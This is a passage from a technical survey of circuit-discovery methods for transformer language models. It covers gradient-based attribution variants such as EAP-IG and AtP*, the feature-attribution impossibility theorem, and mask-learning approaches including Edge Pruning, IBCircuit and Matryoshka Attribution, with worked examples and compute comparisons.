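EAP-IG combines EAP with integrated gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, build the path between the inputs. Words cannot be blended, but their embeddings can. If e and e′ are the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, and m is the number of steps, the score is

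(z_u(x′) − z_u(x))ᵀ × (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂Y/∂i_v, with the model run on e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass and gives gradients for all edges, so m steps take about m times as much compute as EAP. With m = 1, the only point on the path is the original prompt, and the method reduces to EAP. KL divergence becomes usable as a metric because its gradient is generally not zero at the blended inputs.

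The other form, which Hanna and colleagues attribute to Marks and colleagues, keeps the original prompt and blends the activation of the sending node:

(z_u(x′) − z_u(x))ᵀ × (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂Y/∂i_v, with z_u ← z_u(x′) + (k/m)(z_u(x) − z_u(x′))

Blending an early node's activation changes the inputs of all later nodes, so nodes in different layers cannot share a run. Heads in the same layer can, because they do not feed one another. Mueller and colleagues report that, with m steps and L layers, the number of passes is proportional to m × L for the activation form and to m for the input form. GPT-2 small has 24 layers when attention and MLP blocks are counted separately, so five steps take 120 passes for the activation form and five for the input form.

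Different programs use the name EAP-IG for different formulas. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library and gives a formula for EAP-IG that uses a path between two values of the receiving node's input, which matches neither formula above. Another program blends the activations of all nodes in the same run, which is faster but mixes their effects. Hanna and colleagues compared that shortcut with their own input form on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and the input form gave more faithful circuits on every task except IOI. The input form did about as well as the slower activation form.

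EAP-IG seems to need few steps. Integrated gradients normally takes between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5% of the exact integral, but Hanna and colleagues found that faithfulness was similarly high at every setting they tried from three to fifty steps, and they chose five. They suggest that few steps are enough because the two prompts produce similar activations, whereas integrated gradients is usually used to compare an image with a black rectangle. They also compared EAP-IG with an average of the gradients on the two prompts, which uses no intermediate points. EAP-IG was better on only one task, subject–verb agreement.

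### Why better circuits need not mean better estimates

There is mixed evidence that EAP-IG estimates exact effects more accurately than EAP, which is why one would expect it to find more faithful circuits. Hanna and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small and compared the exact effects with both methods' estimates. EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP scores always had a lower one. But the average error of EAP-IG was not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the exact ranking than EAP's did. Its ranking overlapped more with the exact one only among roughly the top 50 edges. The two kinds of correlation can differ because an ordinary correlation depends mostly on the few large effects, while a rank correlation over all edges depends mostly on the order of thousands of edges that hardly matter.

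The input form is also likely to differ from exact patching, however many steps it uses, because blending the inputs changes every component together. The gradient for one component therefore comes from runs in which the others have changed too. Two smooth functions that behave like the OR and AND gates discussed earlier illustrate this. Let a and b both rise from 0 on the counterfactual input to 1 on the original, in proportion to the blend. The table gives each effect of a, with the same sign convention as the removal effect. The values for b are the same.

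| Output | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Score averaged along the input path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − ab (either is enough) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ab (both are needed) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the first function, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which falls from 1 to 0 along the path and averages 0.5. The input form of EAP-IG therefore detects both components of this gate, which exact removal misses. If the experimenter blends only a and leaves b at 1, the gradient is 0 throughout, so the score is 0, the same as the removal effect. The activation form works this way for nodes in different layers, so it comes closer to exact patching and also misses redundant components.

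This may partly explain why exact effects do not always give the most faithful circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while neither circuit based on exact effects reached that level. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have become fully faithful by omitting heads that work against the right answer. On IOI with the logit difference, by contrast, circuits based on exact effects soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6.

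### Repairing attention and cancellation

AtP\* corrects attribution patching in two places where it tends to fail, rather than averaging over a path. The first is the softmax, the function that turns a head's attention scores into weights that sum to 1. When only one score varies, the weight w on that position follows an S-shaped curve with slope w(1 − w). Suppose the score is 6 on the original prompt and −2 after the swap. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. A query or key that shifts the head's attention to another position would therefore seem to have almost no effect.

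Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the swapped query or key, which gives the exact change in the attention weights. They multiply this change by the gradient with respect to those weights, so they use a linear approximation only for the steps after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In their experiments on Pythia-12B, the worst underestimates were common among queries and keys whose swap changed attention a lot, and the correction removed many of these underestimates.

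The second problem is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is −1.0 and the indirect effect is +0.9, the total is −0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10%, as +0.99, gives a total of −0.01, a tenth of the true size. To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers.

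Suppose one layer of a 12-layer model carries the whole indirect effect. The estimate is −1.0 when that layer is blocked, 0 when the component's own layer is blocked, and −0.01 when any one of the other ten is blocked. The combined score is (1.0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.1. It matches the true size exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer disappears from the ranking.

The evidence that cancellation explains the underestimates is weaker than the evidence about attention. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons whose rank improved greatly with the correction for cancellation. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, which is consistent with other effects cancelling most of it. The third had no direct effect, so either its indirect effects cancelled one another or the underestimate had another cause. Cancellation also varies between prompt pairs, and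 averaging over many pairs reduces the benefit of correcting for it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for single prompt pairs, the attention correction alone for heads over a set of prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over a set of prompts.

No correction guarantees that the top of the ranking includes every important component. Kramár and colleagues check the remaining components statistically by patching random subsets of them. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. They use the differences to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest undetected effect. The check assumes that effects roughly add up within a subset, so it can miss strongly redundant components.

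### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching, AttnLRP and GIM still multiply an activation difference by a gradient, but they modify how the backward pass treats particular operations in a transformer (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution*). The modified gradient is no longer the derivative of the output, but it is meant to describe the effect of a large change better than the true derivative does.

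Relevance patching takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back through a network. For a function of one number, such as a neuron's activation function, the rule replaces the slope f′(x) with the ratio f(x)/x. In the saturation example, the slope at 2 is 0, but the ratio is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input change of −2 gives the correct output change of −1. The ratio is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point, so it works well when the counterfactual value is near zero. If the counterfactual value is 1, the ratio gives an estimate of −0.5, but the exact change is 0, which is also the ordinary gradient's estimate.

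*RelP* (2025) measures how well relevance patching and attribution patching correlate with exact effects on 100 IOI prompts, in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. It reports a closer match for relevance patching, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs, which are larger components where one would expect a linear estimate to be poor. The comparison covers one task, and matching single-component effects more closely would not reveal redundancy that exact patching misses.

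AttnLRP belongs to the same tradition and has a special rule for products, such as the product of attention weights and values in an attention head. For a product wv, multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns wv to each factor, which counts the output twice. AttnLRP assigns half of wv to each factor, so the contributions add up to the output.

GIM deals with self-repair inside the softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both hold the value 5. If the score of one position falls slightly, some of its weight moves to the other and the output stays at 5. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, although the output would change if both positions lost the head's attention. GIM computes this part of the backward pass with a softmax that spreads the weights more evenly. If a third position holds the value 0 and the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2,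 the average is 4, and the gradient for each of the first two scores is proportional to 0.4 × (5 − 4) = 0.4.

Normalisation layers cause a similar problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its size, so if a component only makes the vector longer, its gradient through the layer is zero. Nanda recommended treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues think this would probably help most with large components, such as the whole residual stream, but they did not test that.

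### Letting the model shape the path

EAP-GP changes the path used by EAP-IG but not the backward rules. Seth and colleagues describe a path that starts at the embeddings of the original prompt. Each step has the same length and moves in the direction that most reduces the squared distance between the current output and the output on the counterfactual prompt. The score is again the activation difference multiplied by the gradients collected along the path. The path is meant to spend fewer steps in flat regions, where a gradient contributes nothing. EAP-GP takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps, because it also has to find each direction.

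The fixed step length keeps the path moving where the gradient is small, but not where it is zero, because a zero gradient has no direction to follow. In the example with min(x, 1), the output is constant around x = 2, so the path cannot leave its starting point. A straight path gets out of the flat region because its direction does not depend on the gradient. Real networks are rarely exactly flat in every direction, but a very small gradient may be a poor guide to where the counterfactual lies.

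### Information flow routes

Information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita, scores edges without a counterfactual or a gradient. According to Mueller and colleagues, it includes the edge from u to v if the output of u closely resembles the input of v. It treats this resemblance as evidence that u supplied much of v's input. The method takes little compute and applies to any text, including text with no natural counterfactual.

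Its scores have no direct connection to the answer under study. Suppose the input of v is the sum of two outputs, (10, 0) from node A and (0, 1) from node B. On the counterfactual prompt, A's output is the same but B's is (0, −1). The cosine similarity with the sum, (10, 1), is 0.995 for A's output and only 0.10 for B's, so A scores as far more important. But swapping A's output between the prompts changes nothing, so only B can account for the difference in the answer. A might still matter for some other aspect of the behaviour, such as the fact that the answer is a name. Resemblance alone cannot show that either, because v's output may not depend on the part of its input that A supplies.

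### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients has a mathematical property that seems to recommend it, since the scores add up to the change in output that they are meant to explain. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this property can make scores useless for some questions. They study methods that score the features of an input x relative to a baseline, which here means a single reference input x′. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

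- A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The argument behind the theorem is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness fixes the feature's score at f(x) − f(x′), whatever the function does between x′ and x. The three functions below all equal 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at x = 2.

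| Function | Score | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| max(x − 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 1 | −1 |

Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near x and any score, there is a model with both. The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the region near x being considered, and that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model's behaviour elsewhere to be adjusted with straight-line pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

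They express the consequence as a test between two claims about the model, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. The test's specificity is its lowest chance of being right over all models for which the first claim holds, and its sensitivity is the same for the second claim. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

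A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. This result concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

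The theorem concerns input features, but the activations at one layer are inputs to the rest of the network, so the same question arises for components. The theorem rules out using such a score to predict the effect of slightly strengthening or weakening a component. Circuit researchers usually want to know what happens when the component takes its counterfactual value instead. That value is the baseline, so it cannot lie outside the region in question and the theorem does not apply. When one component is blended on its own, completeness guarantees that its score equals the exact effect of removing it, as the score of 1 does for all three functions in the table.

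With several components, the scores must still add up to the total change, but a single score need not equal the effect of swapping that component. The OR gate, the AND gate and the average considered above all give a and b a score of 0.5, although the removal effects are 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. The scores therefore show that both components are involved, but not whether removing one would do any damage.

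Two of the methods in this section fall outside the theorem for the simpler reason that they are not complete. One is plain attribution patching, as its score of 0 for min(x, 1) shows. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a plain gradient is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes, but a swap to the counterfactual is seldom small. The other is the input form of EAP-IG, which is not complete because an activation does not usually change in a straight line when the input does. For example, if the activation is t² and the output is the square of the activation, the output changes by 1 as the input t goes from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to the activation is 2t², which averages 2/3, so the score is 2/3. Falling outside the theorem does not make a method's scores informative, so each method still needs testing against the effects it is supposed to predict.

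Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it, as exact patching does for single components. This approach can take a lot of computation. In their example, a 90% chance of detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. They also suggest methods that directly optimise the task of interest.

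Arora and colleagues present their method, MAttr, as one of these. It learns scores by training them to keep the model's output intact when low-scoring components are ablated, although a single training step gives, in expectation, a form of integrated gradients. They give two reasons why the theorem does not apply to MAttr. The first is that only the order of its scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing and they need not add up to anything. This is correct but a weak reason, since one can also keep only the order of integrated-gradients scores, and doing so adds no information. The second, which they consider more important, is that the user chooses the loss and training reduces it directly. A researcher who wants a small set of components that preserves the behaviour can therefore optimise for that without first estimating the effect of each component alone. The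 resulting scores are only as good as the chosen loss, and they do not predict the effect of removing a single component unless the loss includes it.

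## Learning which components to keep by optimisation

Mask learning treats the search for a circuit as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each component gets a trainable number z between 0 and 1, called its mask. During training, the component passes on

z × h + (1 − z) × h(x′)

where h is the value it computes in the current run and h(x′) is its value on the counterfactual prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the component, a mask of 0 ablates it, and a mask in between blends the two values. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to lower a loss of the form

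loss = lost behaviour + λ × size of the circuit

The usual measure of lost behaviour is either the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the masked model, or the negative logit difference. With KL divergence alone, training could leave every mask at 1, so the size term penalises each component that is kept. After training, a threshold turns every mask into 0 or 1.

Each optimisation step covers every component with one forward and one backward pass, as attribution patching does. The total compute depends on how many steps a run needs and how many runs the experimenter needs to find good settings.

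### What joint training can and cannot find

Because all the masks change together, training can find combinations that single-component effects miss. Take the smooth versions of the OR and AND gates used earlier, and let a and b now be the masks of the two components. If the lost behaviour is 1 minus the output and λ is 0.1, the losses are:

| Output | Keep neither | Keep one | Keep both |
|---|---|---|---|
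| a + b − ab (either is enough) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ab (both are needed) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The mask with the lowest loss keeps one component of the OR gate and both components of the AND gate. This improves on exact removal, which gives both components of the OR gate an effect of zero. Mask learning also works in principle for max(min(a, b), min(c, d)), where all four components have zero effect in both directions, because the smallest circuit that preserves the output is one complete pair.

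But the size penalty makes the learned circuit omit one component of the OR gate, although the model uses both. Which one it keeps depends on the starting values and on chance. Training can also fail to reach the lowest loss. If both masks of the AND gate start at 0, the gradient of the output with respect to each mask is zero, so only the penalty affects them.

Applying a threshold to the trained masks can cause further damage. With both masks of the OR gate at 0.5, the output is 0.75, which looks acceptable during training. A threshold of 0.6 then discards both components, and the output falls to 0. Methods differ mainly in how they avoid such intermediate masks while still allowing gradient-based training.

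A simple approach is to compute the mask as σ(s/τ), where s is the trainable score, σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and τ is a temperature that falls during training. Arora and colleagues used this method, differentiable binary masking (DBM), as a baseline and lowered τ from 50 to 0.1. A component with a score of 1 has a mask of 0.505 at the starting temperature and 0.99995 at the final one.

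### The hard concrete distribution

Many mask-learning methods instead draw each mask at random from the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2018. The trainable score sets how likely the mask is to be exactly 0, exactly 1 or something in between. In the form that Arora and colleagues give, a random number u between 0 and 1 and a score α determine the mask in two steps:

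s = σ((1/β) log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The second step stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips it. Every s below 1/12 therefore gives a mask of exactly 0, and every s above 11/12 gives exactly 1. The constant β controls how much the randomness matters. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

| log α | Mask is 0 | Mask is in between | Mask is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
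| −2 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 0 | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| 2 | 1% | 59% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 17% | 83% |

For a given u, the mask is an ordinary function of the score, so backpropagation can compute how changing the score would change the loss. The gradient is zero when the mask is clipped to 0 or 1, so the network's behaviour affects a score's updates only in runs where its mask lies between those values.

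The distribution also makes the size term differentiable. The number of non-zero masks changes in whole units, so it has no useful gradient. The probability that a mask is non-zero, σ(β(log α + log 11)), changes smoothly with the score, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected size of the circuit.

Subnetwork probing (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) combines these parts. It learns a mask for each node by gradient descent, with a penalty that *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu et al., 2025) describes as the probability that the mask is non-zero. The experimenter has to choose the learning rate and λ. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit, but nobody can tell beforehand which value will give, say, 20 heads, so comparing methods at a fixed size takes several runs.

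### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, applies hard concrete masks to edges and lets the experimenter state the desired size directly. If t is the target share of edges to remove and s is now the expected share removed under the current scores, the size term is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Training adjusts the scores to lower the total loss, and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. Suppose the target is to remove 95% of edges and the masks so far remove 80%. Because of this gap of 0.15, λ₁ grows at every step until removing more edges lowers the total loss despite the damage to the behaviour. When the masks reach the target, the gap is zero and λ₁ stops growing. The experimenter no longer has to guess a penalty weight, but must still choose a target and a learning rate for the scores.

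Bhaskar and colleagues measure the lost behaviour by KL divergence. Arora and colleagues, who adapted the method to nodes, report that Bhaskar and colleagues' code raises the size term gradually over 83% of training. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, one run took 5,000 training steps for edges or 3,000 for nodes. Each run has one target size, so scoring a circuit at many sizes takes many runs. Arora and colleagues trained the node version and DBM at eight or nine settings on most tasks and used the best-fitting run for each size. This took about 50 times as much compute as their own method.

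The separately trained circuits were similar. For each pair of runs on a task, Arora and colleagues calculated what share of the smaller circuit's nodes also belonged to the larger one. The average was 97% for DBM and 90% for the node version of Edge Pruning, although Edge Pruning's average fell to 80% on a multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that taking circuits of every size from a single ranking would lose little on these tasks.

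### Uniform gradient sampling and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024) changed two parts of the method. One change, uniform gradient sampling, affects how training obtains a gradient for the choice between keeping an edge and ablating it. Each edge has a probability p of being in the circuit. Suppose the loss is 0.2 with the edge and 1.0 without it, and everything else is fixed. The expected loss is 1.0 − 0.8p, so its derivative with respect to p is −0.8. Computing this derivative directly would take two runs for every edge.

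Gradients can give the same number, because the difference between the two losses equals the integral of the loss's derivative as the mask goes from 0 to 1. The derivative at a mask value drawn uniformly from that range is −0.8 on average. This is integrated gradients applied to a mask, with one random point per run instead of several evenly spaced ones. To cover many edges at once, uniform gradient sampling gives some of them a uniformly drawn mask in each run and sets the rest to 0 or 1 according to their current probabilities. The estimate for one edge therefore reflects its effect within circuits that are likely under those probabilities, although some of the other edges are partly ablated too.

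Researchers still have to tune the learning rate and the weight of the size penalty, and gradients computed at single random points are noisy. Arora and colleagues report that published runs of the method used between 7,200 and 114,000 training sequences per task.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with a single constant, the same for all prompts, chosen to minimise the ablated model's loss. The constant carries no information about the individual prompt, so the remaining loss is due to that missing information, whereas other constants can increase the loss for other reasons too.

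For example, suppose an activation is 0 on three quarters of the prompts and 8 on the rest, and the later layers compute min(x, 1). The correct outputs are then 0 and 1. The table shows the mean squared error of the output for three constants.

| Constant | Output on every prompt | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the activation, 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.25 |
| Optimal, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

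The mean is an unusually bad choice here because it lies in the region where the later layers give their maximum output. Using it would overestimate how much the model depends on this activation. Finding the optimal constants in a real network requires training a vector for every component, either beforehand or together with the masks. These constants also depend on the prompts and the loss. A circuit trained with optimal constants may do worse when a benchmark ablates the other components with counterfactual values, since it may rely on the constants that replaced those components in training.

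### Noise in place of a counterfactual

IBCircuit replaces activations with random noise, so training needs no counterfactual prompt. For a head with activation h, the masked value is

λh + (1 − λ)ε

where λ is now the trainable mask and ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the head's activations over the current batch of prompts. The edge version applies the same formula separately to each copy of a node's output. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model's output plus a weighted penalty on the information that passes through the masks. This is an application of the information bottleneck principle, which looks for a summary that retains what matters for the output and as little else as possible.

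For a single activation one standard deviation from its mean, the penalty is 0 when λ = 0, 0.44 when λ = 0.5 and 2.21 when λ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1. A head therefore keeps a clear signal only if noise would harm the output by more than the penalty. Bian and colleagues' formula for a whole network is harder to interpret. It adds up the noise weights of all components before taking a logarithm, but a minus sign, presumably a misprint, makes the sum negative and the logarithm undefined.

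The main setting is the weight of the penalty. In the experiments by Bian and colleagues, a larger weight gave a lower average λ after the same number of steps, but also a larger KL divergence. Training without the penalty recovered the hand-found IOI heads slightly less well, and training without the KL term did much worse. After training, the user chooses how many heads or edges to keep and takes those with the highest λ. Each training step needs a forward and a backward pass through the noisy model, as well as the full model's output for comparison.

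Bian and colleagues see an advantage in not having to design a counterfactual for each task. However, the noise has the same drawback as a mean taken over IOI prompts. If a head's activation is the same on every prompt in the batch, the noise equals that activation and the head appears unnecessary. The mask can therefore only reflect information that varies within the batch. Bian and colleagues do use counterfactual prompts in their evaluation, replacing the activations outside the finished circuit with ones from prompts with other names.

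Their comparison of Gaussian noise with hard concrete masks is difficult to interpret. They write that hard concrete masks scored better on the task metric for Greater-Than, except in circuits of fewer than about 45 nodes. They then dismiss the small circuits as unimportant and conclude that Gaussian noise is better in the larger ones, which follows only if the first statement is reversed. IBCircuit was better than subnetwork probing, attribution patching and ACDC at recovering the heads that other researchers had found by hand for IOI, but worse than ACDC for Greater-Than.

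IBCircuit can run on larger models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 2.2 million edges, its IOI circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges kept a higher logit difference than EAP circuits of the same size.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), the method by Arora and colleagues, has no size penalty. Instead, it fixes the total of the masks at a budget k and changes k at random from step to step, so one training run covers circuits of every size. The name refers to Russian dolls that fit inside one another. Training works as follows for N components:

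1. Set all N scores to 0.
2. Draw a budget k uniformly from 1 to N − 1, and draw a pair of prompts.
3. Find the number c for which the masks σ(s + c) of all components add up to k.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, blending each component with its counterfactual value according to its mask.
5. Compute the loss, usually the negative logit difference, and use its gradient to update the scores. Return to step 2.

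The mask in step 3 is called a sigmoid top-k mask. The sum of the masks rises steadily with c, so a computer can find the right c by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. For three components with scores 2, 0 and −1, the masks are:

| Budget | c | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −1.24 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| k = 2 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

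Each row adds up to its budget. A larger budget raises every mask without changing the order of the components. Adding a constant to all the scores does not change the masks, because c falls by the same amount. After training, the circuit of size k consists of the k components with the highest scores, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

Because the sum is fixed, raising one component's mask lowers the others. This competition replaces the size penalty. Let g be the derivative of the logit difference with respect to a component's mask z. A gradient step changes the component's score in proportion to

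z(1 − z) × (g − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of g over all components, weighted by z(1 − z). Suppose the derivatives for the three components are 1, 2 and 0 when k = 1. The weighted average is 1.18, and a step of size 1 changes the scores by −0.04, +0.14 and −0.10. The first component helps the right answer, but its score falls because it helps less than the average. The factor z(1 − z) makes the largest changes to components with masks near 0.5, whose place in or out of the circuit is least settled.

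A single ordering cannot always contain the best circuit of every size. Suppose component A alone restores 60% of the behaviour. B and C restore 10% each alone but 100% together, and any other pair restores at most 70%. The best single component is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ordering is right for both sizes. MAttr minimises the average loss over budgets, so it would have to trade one size off against the other. The high overlap between separately trained masks suggests that such conflicts are uncommon among nodes, but Arora and colleagues did not measure the overlap for edges.

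### How MAttr relates to gradient estimates

The derivative g is an activation difference times a gradient, the same kind of product that attribution patching uses, and is known in the feature attribution literature as input-times-gradient. Ordinary attribution patching computes it once in the unmodified model, whereas MAttr computes it repeatedly in partly ablated models.

Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step gives a form of integrated gradients. At the start, all scores are 0, so every mask equals t = k/N and every factor z(1 − z) equals t(1 − t). Drawing k at random is then the same as drawing a random point on a path from the fully ablated model (t = 0) to the full model (t = 1). With plain gradient descent, the expected change in a component's score is proportional to G minus the average G of all components, where

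G = ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) g(t) dt

The result is approximate, with an error that shrinks as N grows. The weight 6t(1 − t) is largest in the middle of the path. The path also differs from those in the two forms of EAP-IG, because it blends every component by the same fraction and recomputes each one's value from already blended inputs.

The distribution of k determines the weight along the path, which can change how the components rank. Suppose the output is (a + b − ab) + cd, an OR gate plus an AND gate. With k drawn uniformly, G is 0.5 for all four components. A log-uniform distribution, which draws small values of k more often, changes the weight to 2(1 − t). G is then 2/3 for a and b but only 1/3 for c and d. This is reasonable, since a circuit with room for only one component can turn on the OR gate but not the AND gate.

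Further steps make MAttr differ from integrated gradients. Once a scores slightly higher than b, its mask is higher at every budget. The derivative for b is 1 − a, so b gains less than a, and the gap widens. Integrated gradients would rank two equally useful copies side by side, while MAttr tends to move one down. A low rank may therefore mean that a component duplicates a higher-ranked one, even if the model makes full use of both.

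Arora and colleagues tested how much the later steps contribute. They measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better, and averaged it over 12 combinations of model and task. On nodes, MAttr scored 2.06 with learning and 1.33 without it. The score without learning is close to the 1.30 that integrated gradients scored with ten steps, as the theory suggests. Competition between components also mattered, since the average fell to 1.39 when Arora and colleagues left the dependence of c on the scores out of the backward pass.

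The evidence for blended masks is less clear. One alternative is a straight-through estimator, which uses masks of exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass and computes the gradient as if they were smooth. This lowered the average slightly for nodes, from 2.06 to 1.96, but raised it for edges, from 6.59 to 6.88. A cruder estimator that passes the gradient straight to the scores gave a ranking no better than random on IOI in one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

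### Settings and costs of MAttr

MAttr needs a learning rate and, for small components, a carefully chosen optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, divides each score's update by the recent size of that score's gradient plus a small constant ε. The first update is proportional to g/(|g| + ε), where g now stands for the gradient of the score. With the standard ε of 10⁻⁸, gradients of 0.001 and 0.1 both give an update of about 1, so the difference in size disappears. With ε = 0.01, the updates are 0.09 and 0.91.

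The standard ε works well for heads, MLP blocks and edges, but not for neurons. Researchers had previously used interventions to identify important neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for four arithmetic tasks. Arora and colleagues found that MAttr ranked these neurons near the top with ε = 0.01, but found them no more often than chance with the standard ε. Plain gradient descent also ranked them highly, and it uses less memory because it does not store running averages for every score.

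Arora and colleagues trained MAttr for 500 steps on nodes and 5,000 on edges, with one backward pass per step. The table gives the number of passes per task in their comparison. These are backward passes, except for exact patching, which needs only forward passes.

| Method | Components | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|
| MAttr | nodes | 500 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | nodes | 500 to 5,000 |
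| Edge Pruning adapted to nodes, one size | nodes | 3,000 |
| Exact patching | nodes | 63,000 to 144,000 |
| MAttr | edges | 5,000 |
| Edge Pruning, one size | edges | 5,000 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | edges | 7,200 to 114,000 |

The figures leave out the runs needed to find a good learning rate. The best ranking can also take more than 500 steps, since ten times as many raised MAttr's average on nodes from 2.06 to 2.30.

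The choice of loss affects the result more than these settings do. A loss that maximises the logit difference has no target value, so training keeps increasing the difference even after the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Across ten tasks, training on logit difference gave an average area of 1.67, while training on KL divergence gave 0.98. Circuits that match the full model at most sizes should have an area near 1. Both losses scored 0.52 on a measure of how often small circuits still rank the right answer first. A larger area alone is therefore not a good reason to choose a loss when the goal is a circuit that imitates the model.

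The same method can score a model's weights if the masks blend the weights of two checkpoints of the model instead of its activations on two prompts.

### Ablating the circuit itself

All the methods so far ablate the components outside the circuit and try to preserve the behaviour. JuntaLearner, from *Slaying the Hydra*, does the opposite. It ablates the circuit and tries to remove as much of the behaviour as possible. The two goals can lead to different circuits, as the simple gates show:

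| Output | Needed to preserve the output | Needed to remove the output |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | ablate at most one component | ablate both components |
| min(a, b) | keep both components | ablate either component |

For the OR gate, a method that preserves behaviour can keep just one component, while JuntaLearner must find both. The reverse is true for the AND gate. Arora and colleagues confirmed that the choice of which components to ablate matters by training a version of MAttr that ablates the top k. It did better than the standard version when they evaluated circuits by ablating them, and worse when they ablated everything else.

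In JuntaLearner, each component has a trainable score. At every step, the method draws several sets of k components, ablates each set on the same batch of prompt pairs and measures the effect of removing it. It then adjusts the scores to make sets with large effects more likely. To draw a set, it adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every score and takes the k highest. This is equivalent to drawing components one after another without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −1, the probabilities of being in the set are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.99, 0.74 and 0.27 when k = 2. In any one run, each component is either fully ablated or left alone. Drawing a set is not differentiable, so the backward pass uses a straight-through estimator.

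The set size k shrinks during training instead of varying at random. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues start with 142 of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B and reduce this to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7. Large sets are useful at the start because redundant components have to appear together before their effect becomes visible. When all heads are equally likely to be chosen, as they are at first, a set of 142 has about a 2% chance of including both members of a given pair, compared with about 1 in 25,000 for a set of 7. The smaller sets used later help separate the heads that matter from those that only appeared alongside them.

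Training moves to the next size when the highest-scoring heads have stopped changing and the gap between the selected heads and the rest is still widening, or when it has used up the steps allotted to the current size. The last size gets all the remaining steps.

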